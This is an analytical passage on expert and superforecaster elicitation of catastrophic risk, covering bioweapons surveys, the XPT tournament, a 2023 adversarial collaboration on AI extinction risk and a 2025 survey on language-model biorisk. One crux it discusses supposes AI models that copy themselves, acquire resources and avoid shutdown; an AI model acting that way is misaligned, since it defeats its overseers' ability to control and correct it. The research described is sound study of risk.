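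Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, applied the method to biological attacks. The US government had paused funding for some influenza experiments that might have made the virus more dangerous, so that it could weigh their risks and benefits. One risk was that someone would misuse the results, so the government needed some idea of how likely a biological attack was. The team asked 59 experts, in two rounds, how likely an attack was within ten years. Their estimates ranged from almost zero to certainty, and those trained as biologists tended to give lower figures than the rest.

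This panel remained divided after a second round with feedback, and its members' different backgrounds may explain why. A biologist who has watched routine experiments fail may give a low figure because few attackers would succeed, while a security analyst who has read about terrorists' ambitions may give a high one because many would try. If each sees only the other's percentage, neither learns what they disagree about. Biologists may also have had a professional interest in low estimates, since a high one strengthened the case for restricting their research.

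The same team had more success with questions about policy. *Expert Views on Biological Threat Characterization for the U.S. Government* (Watson, Watson and colleagues, 2017) reported experts' views on defensive laboratory research into what an attacker might do. The experts' answers supported continuing that research at the federal level, under continued review, but left open where to draw the "red line" around experiments that nobody should do. People can evidently agree that a programme is worth having without agreeing on the probability that would justify it, although they may then disagree about how far it should go.

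### Two forecasts that came due

A single decade can't show who was right about the bioweapons question, but two surveys from the mid-2000s asked about shorter periods or more specific events. *Expert judgments of pandemic influenza risks* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2006) asked medical experts and experts from other fields how likely H5N1 bird flu was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. The virus was then killing poultry and some of the people who caught it. The medical experts' median was 15%, and the non-medical experts' was 60%.

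The virus did not start spreading that way in those three years, and a different virus caused the 2009 flu pandemic. The medical experts therefore did better, but the result is only modest evidence for their view. Their median forecast gave the virus an 85% chance of not spreading that way, and the other group's gave it 40%, so the result should shift the odds toward the medical experts' view by a factor of about two.

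Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, collected forecasts on a larger scale in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005). He sent questionnaires to 132 national security experts whose opinions he valued, and 85 replied. Their median estimate of the chance of a major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths was 10% over five years and 20% over ten. The means were 19.7% and 32.6%. Of the 79 who answered the ten-year question, three put the chance below 4% and four put it at 97% or more.

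Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) report in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* that no such attack followed, nor did any of the nuclear, chemical or radiological attacks in the survey. They judged the experts to be poor predictors. In one test, they treat the average five-year answers as a steady rate of attack, which gives roughly even odds of no attack in fifteen years, and they compare this with flipping a coin. Their judgment is too harsh, because an outcome that was given even odds is hardly evidence against the forecast, and an expert who said 20% for the decade expected it to pass without an attack. But the four experts who were nearly or completely certain of an attack were plainly wrong.

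Booker and colleagues also reconstructed 651 individual answers from the survey's charts and found that the type of weapon and the length of the period (five or ten years) explained only 8% of the variation. The rest came from everything else, including who was answering. Lugar did not publish individual answers, so nobody could check whether profession mattered. Many respondents also seem to have answered exactly 50%, which can mean "I don't know" but still pulls up the mean.

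Lugar warned that his survey was not a scientific poll. He meant it to draw attention to the spread of weapons, and he telephoned some of the experts to encourage them to reply. Even so, of the 119 later documents that Booker and colleagues found citing the survey, 105 used its results with little or no criticism.

### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave experts far more time and better reasons to listen to one another. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including 14 specialists in biological risk. Participants spent dozens of hours on forecasts about pandemics, AI, nuclear war and climate change between June and October 2022, finishing a month before the release of ChatGPT.

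Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes the stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and finally showed everyone what other groups had written. Participants could revise their forecasts after each stage.

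The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. For some questions they also rewarded participants for predicting their peers' forecasts, because forecasts about 2100 would resolve too late for accuracy prizes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants also had an incentive to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Unlike Delphi panellists, who can ignore opposing arguments without penalty, participants had an incentive to understand them.

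Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports the biology results. The table gives each group's median forecast for events by 2100. "Natural" covers any pathogen that is not genetically engineered, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people within five years | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
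| Natural pathogen kills over 1% within five years | 3.63% | 8.14% | 2.2 |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% within five years | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% within five years | 1% | 0.85% | 0.9 |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 5.6 |

The groups' forecasts were fairly close except on extinction from an engineered pathogen. Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe gives a rough estimate of how often an engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would go on to kill nearly everyone. The estimate is about one in three for the experts and one in eighty for the superforecasters. Most of the hundredfold gap in their extinction forecasts therefore comes from disagreement about what would happen after a catastrophe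 had begun, rather than about whether one would start.

The written arguments from the tournament explain some of the smaller gaps. Most teams estimated from history that a natural pathogen would kill over 1% of people about once in 300 years, which implies a 20–24% chance by 2100. Both groups' forecasts ended well below that, mainly because of modern medicine, but the superforecasters lowered theirs more. Participants disagreed about which bioweapons events to count. Counting only confirmed uses gave a base rate of zero for most of the questions, and including attempts or suspected cases would have raised it. They also argued about why anyone would choose a weapon that is hard to build and impossible to aim. Some replied that a state without nuclear weapons might want one as a deterrent, or that a group might want to kill indiscriminately.

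The experts' answers were hard to reconcile. They gave an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill over 1% of humanity by 2050, yet their median forecasts for biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by then were zero by governments and zero by anyone else. The superforecasters, who were less worried overall, expected more attacks of that size. Williams suggests that one or both groups had not based their overall estimates on the specific ways a disaster could happen, or that the experts had other causes in mind, such as a release by an AI system. The medians may also have been distorted because few experts answered some of these questions. A facilitator of the kind that Budnitz and colleagues recommended for earthquake studies would have shown the experts the mismatch and asked them about it.

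### Four months without agreement

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months neither the superforecasters nor the experts had materially changed the other group's views on the tournament's subjects. On extinction from an engineered pathogen, the two groups moved further apart, as the superforecasters' median fell by about a factor of ten and the experts' rose slightly. The same pattern appears among those who answered both times, so dropouts did not cause it.

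This result is weaker evidence about the effect of debate than it seems, because the organisers kept the questions on catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the discussions. They feared that participants would write down something dangerous, so they asked those questions only in surveys before and after. Participants did debate pandemics that kill 1% of people, and on that question the final medians differed by a factor of two or three.

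Karger and colleagues think the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially. They find it easier to explain if people sought to confirm what they already believed, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would prove them wrong. In support, they note that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run. Still, honest people who start from very different probabilities can hear the same argument and stay far apart, as the scientists in the BPA dispute did. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said that participants' beliefs about different risks were correlated. Someone who expects disaster from several unrelated sources probably has a general view of how fragile the world is, and an argument about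 virology won't change it much. In a 2023 follow-up on AI, the institute tested whether longer and more focused discussion would help.

### Scoring the first answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had badly underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, expecting cheaper hydrogen and more carbon capture than actually occurred.

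The superforecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, which is a reason to question their low estimates for engineered pathogens. But this doesn't show that the biorisk experts were right. The experts who predicted AI progress better were mostly not the biorisk experts, and predicting an AI's mathematics score takes different skills from predicting an epidemic.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public, but the typical individual did not beat a formula that assumed nothing would change. The group's median forecast was a good deal more accurate than the typical individual's. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, which makes it hard to tell a good forecaster from a merely cautious one.

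The institute also found correlations close to zero between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-run risk. Accurate forecasters were spread across both camps, so performance weighting with the resolved questions as seed questions would have left the estimates of long-run risk about as divided as before.

### Who counts as an expert

In these panels, a person's field predicted their answer fairly well, but people close to the subject were not always more worried. Biologists gave lower estimates than the other participants in the bioweapons study, and medical experts gave lower estimates than outsiders on bird flu. In the XPT, biorisk experts mostly gave higher estimates than generalists.

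Recruitment probably explains much of this. The XPT's organisers found some of their experts through organisations that work on existential risk and through a post on an effective altruism forum, where many people worry about such risks. They acknowledged that these experts were probably more concerned about catastrophe than attendees at an ordinary health security conference. Eight of the 14 were graduate students, and the most common field was health security. Few were laboratory biologists of the kind who had lowered the estimates in 2015. Only seven of the 14 completed the final survey, so the experts' 1% for extinction from an engineered pathogen is the median of seven answers.

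The bird flu survey illustrates how much the choice of whom to invite, by itself, can change a median. A panel of mostly medical experts would have reported a median near 15%, and a panel of mostly outsiders one near 60%.

Choosing between the experts' and the superforecasters' forecasts can decide a policy. Clancy, who works for the funder Open Philanthropy, used the XPT's forecasts to ask whether faster science does more good than harm if it also makes engineered pandemics more likely. By Clancy's estimate, the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. Faster science is worth the superforecasters' level of risk unless one puts an enormous value on the distant future, but in one version of the model it is not worth the experts' level once the future counts for more than about 100 years of present welfare. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters,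 but someone who trusts the seven experts could use the same model to argue for slowing science down.

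## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The tournament's participants had not persuaded one another about AI either, and some readers suspected that the participants had not talked long enough or understood each other's arguments. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more discussion, using adversarial collaboration, a format from psychology.

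Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist and Nobel laureate, coined the term "adversarial collaboration" around 2000 for an alternative to the hostile critiques and replies that researchers usually exchange. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he describes the rules that came out of a long dispute with another psychologist, Ralph Hertwig. The opponents design a study together and commit to precise predictions beforehand, and an arbiter they both trust keeps the records. Both sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose a further experiment after seeing the results. Organisers often also ask each side to show that it can describe the other's position fairly.

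### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described the institute's project in a long report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), and published an article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended the first candidates for this group.

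The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term covered human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

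The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%, so the groups still did not overlap. The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

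### Scoring a crux for one person

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four. Nearly all the questions would have answers by 2030. Participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes, and then the probability of catastrophe if it was.

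Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by its value of information, which measures how far the answer should move one person's forecast. In their example, a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and gives a crux a 20% chance of occurring. The participant's forecast would fall to 6.2% if the crux occurred and rise to 29.7% if it did not. Weighted by probability, these two forecasts must average to the current one (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25), because someone who expected to end up lower on average should already have lowered their forecast. The organisers could therefore ask only for the forecast if the crux occurred and calculate the other.

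The participant does expect to move, though, either down by 18.8 points or up by 4.7. To score such moves, the researchers used a logarithmic scale, which gives small probabilities more weight than counting percentage points would. Let *p* be the current forecast, *c* the chance that the crux occurs, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ the forecasts if it does and does not. The scores in the report match the formula

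*c* × D(*p*₁, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × D(*p*₀, *p*),

where D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log₁₀(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log₁₀((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

In the example, this gives 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.013. The maximum score for this person is 0.244, the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, so the crux scores about 5% of the maximum. That percentage was typical of the concerned participants' own best questions, while the median sceptic's best question scored nearly 10%.

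These percentages are smaller than they would be on an ordinary scale. Measured in percentage points, learning the answer to the crux would change the participant's forecast by 7.5 on average, and learning the final outcome for certain would change it by 37.5, so the crux would be worth a fifth as much as certainty. On either scale, a sceptic can expect their forecast to change only slightly. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because a higher chance would already put their forecast above 0.1%.

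### Scoring a crux for two people

A question can be informative for one person without bringing two people closer together. The researchers therefore also calculated each question's value of discrimination, which measures how much its answer is expected to narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant, for all 121 possible pairs.

The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. The table shows the forecasts of the pair with the median result, whom the report calls Blake and Yael.

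| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of catastrophe if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To weight the two outcomes, the researchers took the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds, which gives a 22% chance that the answer is yes. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly one point smaller than it is now. On the logarithmic scale, learning the answer would close 5.35% of the gap.

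A "yes" would widen the gap between Blake and Yael, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly react. A "no" would narrow it, because Yael would become less worried. By Yael's own probabilities, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, since people should not expect their own forecasts to rise or fall on average. All the expected narrowing comes from giving weight to Blake's lower probability of a "yes". A crux like this one narrows a gap mainly when the two people disagree about the likely answer.

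### Why the disagreement lasted

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement. The evidence is mostly against one of them, that the participants had not engaged with one another or did not understand the other side. In a survey at the end, both groups listed the best arguments on each side, and their lists largely matched. The concerned participants knew that sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The sceptics knew the other side's arguments about rapid progress, commercial pressure and the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

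Rosenberg and colleagues call this evidence "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because a person can summarise an argument without appreciating how strong it is. The concerned participants also put in less than half as many hours as the sceptics, and three of them said they were dissatisfied with the other group.

The groups expected different things to happen by 2030, but these differences explained little of the gap. The table gives each group's median answers to five of the more informative questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row need not average out as one person's answers would.

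| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: catastrophe if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
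| Two major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |

Even the largest changes in the sceptics' forecasts in the table left them at 1%, far below the concerned group. The median participant in each group would not have changed their forecast if American economic growth had averaged 4% a year or if the government had required companies to test AI systems before deployment. However, nobody gave forecasts for several events happening together, and a run of surprises might change forecasts much more than any single one.

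The groups' views were closer on the longer term. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics argued that AI's physical abilities would lag behind its mental ones, that some important tasks would still need people, and that society might choose not to use the most powerful systems.

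The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. The concerned group put the chance of at least one at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. This question changed both the outcomes and the period, so the closer forecasts do not show that the groups disagree mainly about timing. For the wider set of outcomes before 2100, the medians were 35% and 7.6%. Adding the milder harms alone thus cut the ratio between the groups' forecasts from about 170 to less than 5, but widened the gap from 20 to 27 percentage points. Extending the period then reduced both the ratio and the gap.

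The remaining explanation was that the groups differ in how they reason about the world. Sceptics tended to distrust arguments with many steps and to expect slow change because change has usually been slow. Concerned participants thought that past rates were a poor guide to something as new as AI, and gave more weight to theory. Sceptics also thought that many things had to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group thought that many things had to go right for it to survive.

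Their answers about whom they would listen to support the same conclusion. Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about AI safety researchers would not have changed their own views at all if those researchers had become less worried. This may have a reason other than tribal loyalty, since someone's change of mind suggests they have seen good evidence only if you trust their judgement.

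This explanation has the least direct evidence, because the organisers inferred it from what participants wrote and did not test it separately. It may also cover several kinds of disagreement. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates in a popular podcast, classifies the two sides' premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral. A forecasting question can expose a factual or causal disagreement, but it can't settle what counts as a catastrophe or how much risk is acceptable.

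### Limits and replies

With only 22 participants, chance could have changed the ranking of many of the cruxes. The organisers also chose people for holding opposed views and for being good at explaining them, so the results don't show how AI researchers or forecasters in general would respond. Members of the same group also disagreed with each other. When asked whether world economic growth above 15% in some year before 2070 would raise or lower the risk, ten participants said raise, eight said lower and four said neither, and both groups were split.

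Nobody can check the main forecasts before 2100, and there is little evidence that people make accurate conditional forecasts even over short periods. One question was about two incidents by 2030 in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. Concerned participants' median forecast of catastrophe after such incidents was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour. The second figure was lower than their forecast without the incidents. Participants also seemed to misjudge what would change their forecasts. The concerned group mostly expected new policies to make little difference, yet several members lowered their forecasts during the project because of policymakers' interest.

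Readers also found problems with the wording. One who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary considered extremely bad outcomes about five times as likely as extinction, so they found the focus on extinction misleading. Another pointed out that one criterion in the institute's best shared crux was much harder for an AI to meet than the others. If a model met only the easier criteria, the two sides could disagree about whether the event had happened.

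Adversarial collaborations seldom convert anyone, so the lack of convergence counts less against this one than it may seem to. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 people from 13 projects. About 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and most of the rest said it was complicated. None said the results had favoured their opponent more than themselves. Even so, 27 of the 29 would take part in another such project, nine of them with reservations. People who had abandoned a collaboration did not reply, so the survey probably makes the method look better than it is.

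Kahneman thought minds rarely change because people quickly find ways to explain results that contradict their theories. In the early 1980s, he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, ran a series of experiments to settle a disagreement about attention. Each would agree in advance that a certain result would contradict their own theory, but when that result arrived, the loser would find an explanation for it within minutes. Kahneman still thought the method worthwhile, because opponents push for experiments that expose the weak points in a theory. He later spent six or seven years on a joint paper with Gary Klein, who admired the expert intuition that Kahneman distrusted. They agreed on three conditions for trusting an expert's intuition, although neither changed his general attitude toward it.

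Ezra Karger, who helped lead the AI project, has defended mapping a disagreement even when nobody converges. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, he said that policy debates about AI already rest on unstated forecasts, so it helps to state what each side believes even if both are wrong. This defence is reasonable, because a regulator who knows that sceptics would respond to demonstrated abilities and not to theory knows which evidence to fund. But the regulator still has to choose between 0.12% and 20%, and mapping the disagreement does not help with that choice.

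### Collaborations built around experiments

Most adversarial collaborations run experiments instead of asking for forecasts. Several of the projects that Isch and colleagues surveyed or tried to survey were preregistered, meaning the opponents published their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data. One such project tested whether moving the eyes from side to side helps people recall words. Preregistration makes it harder to explain away a result, and survey participants often recommended it.

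Researchers have also begun to use AI to assist adversarial collaborations. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, addresses a dispute about whether people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. Language models organised the information, structured the debate and proposed experiments. A model can generate many designs quickly, and it has no published theory of its own to protect. In a dispute about the dangers of AI, however, a concerned participant might object to letting a language model frame the questions.

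Even a well-designed experiment may miss the main point of a dispute. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* is a December 2025 study from an adversarial collaboration between supporters of rival theories of consciousness. It warns that theorists who look for a test on which every theory makes a prediction may settle for one that is peripheral to them all. Some theories make a prediction only with extra assumptions, so their supporters have little confidence in it and lose little if it fails.

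### Whether biological uplift suits the method better

Rosenberg and colleagues ask whether a similar project on another topic would give similar results. Biological uplift has a clear advantage over existential risk as a topic because researchers can test parts of it within months. A trial comparing novices with and without AI is the kind of demonstration that the sceptics in the 2023 project said would change their views. Repeated trials would also show whether people change their estimates as they said they would.

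An invented example shows how much a trial might narrow the disagreement. A sceptic puts the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.01%, and a worried expert puts it at 2%. The sceptic gives a 20% chance that a new laboratory trial will find a clear benefit from AI, and would move to 0.03% if it did and 0.005% if it did not. The worried expert gives a 60% chance, and would move to 2.6% if it did and 1.1% if it did not. If the two results are weighted as they were for Blake and Yael, the expected gap falls from 1.99 points to about 1.66, or by 17%. The METR question would have closed less than 5% of Blake and Yael's gap in points. The trial closes more mainly because the sceptic and the worried expert expect different results from it.

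Yet they would still differ by a factor of about 87 after a positive result and 220 after a negative one. Much of that difference could be about how many attackers there are and how far an outbreak would spread. A trial with novices could therefore be the kind of peripheral test of the yearly risk that the consciousness researchers describe. It would be a much more direct test of a narrower question, such as how much AI raises a novice's chance of completing a given stage of the work.

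Secrecy would also be a problem, because an adversarial collaboration depends on open argument. The organisers of the earlier tournament kept the most dangerous pathogen questions out of the discussions. Moderators would need to screen what participants wrote, or limit the debate to trial results and probabilities.

New models would make it easy for both camps to explain away an unwelcome result. A worried expert can say the models were out of date if a trial finds no benefit, and a sceptic can say the tasks were too easy if it finds one. Before each trial, participants could therefore write down how far each possible result should change their views, and how much more capable a later model would have to be before they disregarded the result.

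## The 2025 survey on language models and human-caused epidemics

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biologists, biosecurity specialists and superforecasters how much particular advances in AI would change their estimates of the yearly risk of an epidemic. The 2023 project included similar questions about AI and human extinction, but most of the events in those questions were still years away. In the 2025 survey, most participants expected one of the advances to happen after 2030, but it happened within months of their answers.

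### Who took part

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Their co-authors include Josh Rosenberg and Ezra Karger, who had worked on the 2023 project, and Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, which makes the virology test that the survey's best-known question relies on.

According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the study, the 46 experts included faculty from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, people who had attended major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. Of these experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity only and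 17% in laboratory biology only. Most (78%) had a doctorate. The institute also invited superforecasters who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

About three-quarters of this panel reported expertise in laboratory work, whereas few of the biorisk experts in the 2022 tournament were laboratory biologists. The results are therefore harder to dismiss as the opinion of people without laboratory experience. However, biologists who attend a workshop on AI and biosecurity are probably more worried about the subject than other biologists, so recruiting them may still have raised the estimates.

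The panel had no separate group of AI researchers. Every expert fell into one of the three categories above, and the superforecasters were generalists. Participants therefore had to judge how soon language models would reach various milestones without a group of model developers on the panel.

### Thirteen scenarios

The main question was how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. "Human-caused" can include a laboratory accident as well as an attack, so part of an estimate may have nothing to do with language models or bad intentions.

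Participants first gave a baseline forecast with no assumptions about AI. They then made conditional forecasts for thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached a stated level of ability. In the scenarios based on test results, AI had achieved the result by the first quarter of 2026, which left almost two years for it to affect the risk in 2028. Participants also said when they expected AI to reach each level. This design separates the pace of AI progress from its effect on the risk, which people often argue about together. A virologist with no idea how fast AI will improve can still estimate how a given improvement would change the risk.

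The table shows the median expert forecasts that the institute highlighted. The last column is the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years if the yearly risk stayed the same.

| Scenario | Median forecast for 2028 | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
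| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 4% |

Several other test results raised the median by about as much as the virology result did. The superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts', but Williams reported that in the 2022 tournament superforecasters had generally estimated biological risks to be lower than the experts did. The widest gap in that tournament, however, was mostly about how a catastrophe would end, a question the 2025 survey didn't ask.

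### What a median can hide

The institute's chart of the scenarios gives a 95% confidence interval for each median. The interval shows how much the median might change with another sample of similar experts, but it is a poor measure of how much the experts disagree. With 46 answers, it runs roughly from the 17th lowest answer to the 30th lowest. If the 16 most worried experts had all raised their forecasts to 50%, neither the median nor the interval would have changed.

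A later survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, gives some idea of how wide the disagreement could be. It used a different sample and a slightly different outcome, but the median was again 0.3%. A quarter of the forecasts were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, so the middle half spanned a factor of 200. The quartiles don't show whether the answers fell into two clusters or spread evenly between the extremes.

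When answers are that far apart, the pooling rule can change the estimate about as much as the scenario does. An invented panel of five experts who answer 0.001%, 0.005%, 0.3%, 1% and 5% has the same median and quartiles as the later survey. Its mean is 1.26% and its geometric mean is 0.09%. Using the mean instead of the median would raise the estimate about fourfold, nearly as much as the virology result raised the median in the 2025 survey. If the 2025 answers were spread as widely, 0.3% could be far too low for calculating expected deaths.

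The rise in the median from 0.3% to 1.5% also may not describe a typical expert. For example, three experts might have baselines of 0.1%, 0.3% and 1.5%, and move to 0.1%, 1.5% and 1.6% respectively if AI matched the virologists. The median would rise fivefold, even though two of the three would hardly change their minds. To measure how much uplift experts believe in, an analyst should calculate each person's change and then look at how those changes are distributed.

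Professional background is harder to examine. Boddie and colleagues had found biologists less worried about bioweapons than other specialists, so a comparison by field would be valuable, but only eight of the 46 experts (17%) had expertise in laboratory biology alone. A 95% interval for the median of eight answers runs from about the lowest to about the highest, so the survey could easily miss a real difference between the professions.

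### The forecast that failed

The Virology Capabilities Test focuses on working out why an experiment has gone wrong. In its April 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SecureBio describes the test as having 322 questions, some with images, about methods that have both peaceful and harmful uses. It excludes overtly hazardous material. When the test was published, the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists, a result that Zhang and colleagues cite.

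The survey also set a higher bar, matching the best of five teams of virologists, which the median respondent thought AI would not reach until after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* explains that the researchers then ran a study of how well such teams do, because the experts had attached so much risk to this result. As of April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team. The institute thought AI had probably also passed another of the survey's milestones, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

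An error of five years or more is large, and it resembles the errors in the 2022 tournament, in which both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. But some of it may have come from misjudging the virologists. Participants had to predict both how well a team of virologists would score and how fast AI would improve, and anyone who expected the teams to score very high would have given a late date even with an accurate view of AI.

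The failed forecast does not directly discredit the risk estimates, because experts can misjudge when AI will gain a capability and still be right about its consequences. The forecast also makes a poor seed question, since most participants got it wrong and it hardly separates the accurate ones from the rest. The published medians weight every expert equally, regardless of their record. A better test would include many questions about AI and biology that resolve within a year, and could show whether experts with high or low risk estimates understood the subject better. Such a test might not settle anything, however, because accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-run risk.

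### When the condition is already true

Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk is now 1.5%. As with the cruxes in the 2023 project, a consistent forecaster's two conditional forecasts must average to the baseline. If *c* is the chance that AI would match the top team by early 2026 and *r* is the risk if it didn't, then

0.3% = *c* × 1.5% + (1 − *c*) × *r*.

An expert who gave the virology result a 5% chance would therefore put *r* at about 0.24%. When the result arrives, *c* becomes 1 and the equation reduces to 1.5%. *c* can't be above 20%, because *r* would then be negative, so anyone with these two forecasts must have thought an early result unlikely, as most of the panel apparently did.

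There are good reasons not to adopt 1.5% so quickly. The experts answered while imagining a model that could beat a team of virologists, and the real one may be different. In 2025, an expert who had believed the test required real laboratory skill learned either that AI had the skill or that the test didn't require it. For example, an expert might put the yearly risk at 3.3% if AI gives novices real practical help and at 0.3% if it doesn't, and think a pass on the test would make such help 40% likely, which gives the 1.5% forecast. If later evidence cuts the 40% to 10%, the estimate falls to 0.6%, even though the model's score hasn't changed and the expert has been consistent.

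A conditional forecast also differs from an estimate of cause and effect. An expert asked to imagine that AI had passed by early 2026 might reasonably infer that AI was advancing quickly in every field and that attackers would have other new tools by 2028. Some of the increase to 1.5% could come from those inferences. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much that model adds to the risk, which the survey question doesn't isolate.

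Estimating the risk after several conditions are met is no easier. Suppose the virology result and good answers to long written questions would each, alone, raise an expert's forecast from 0.3% to 1.5%. The forecast after both might still be 1.5% if the expert thinks they indicate the same ability, or it might be 2.7% if the expert thinks each adds 1.2 points. Only a question about both results together could show which the expert believes.

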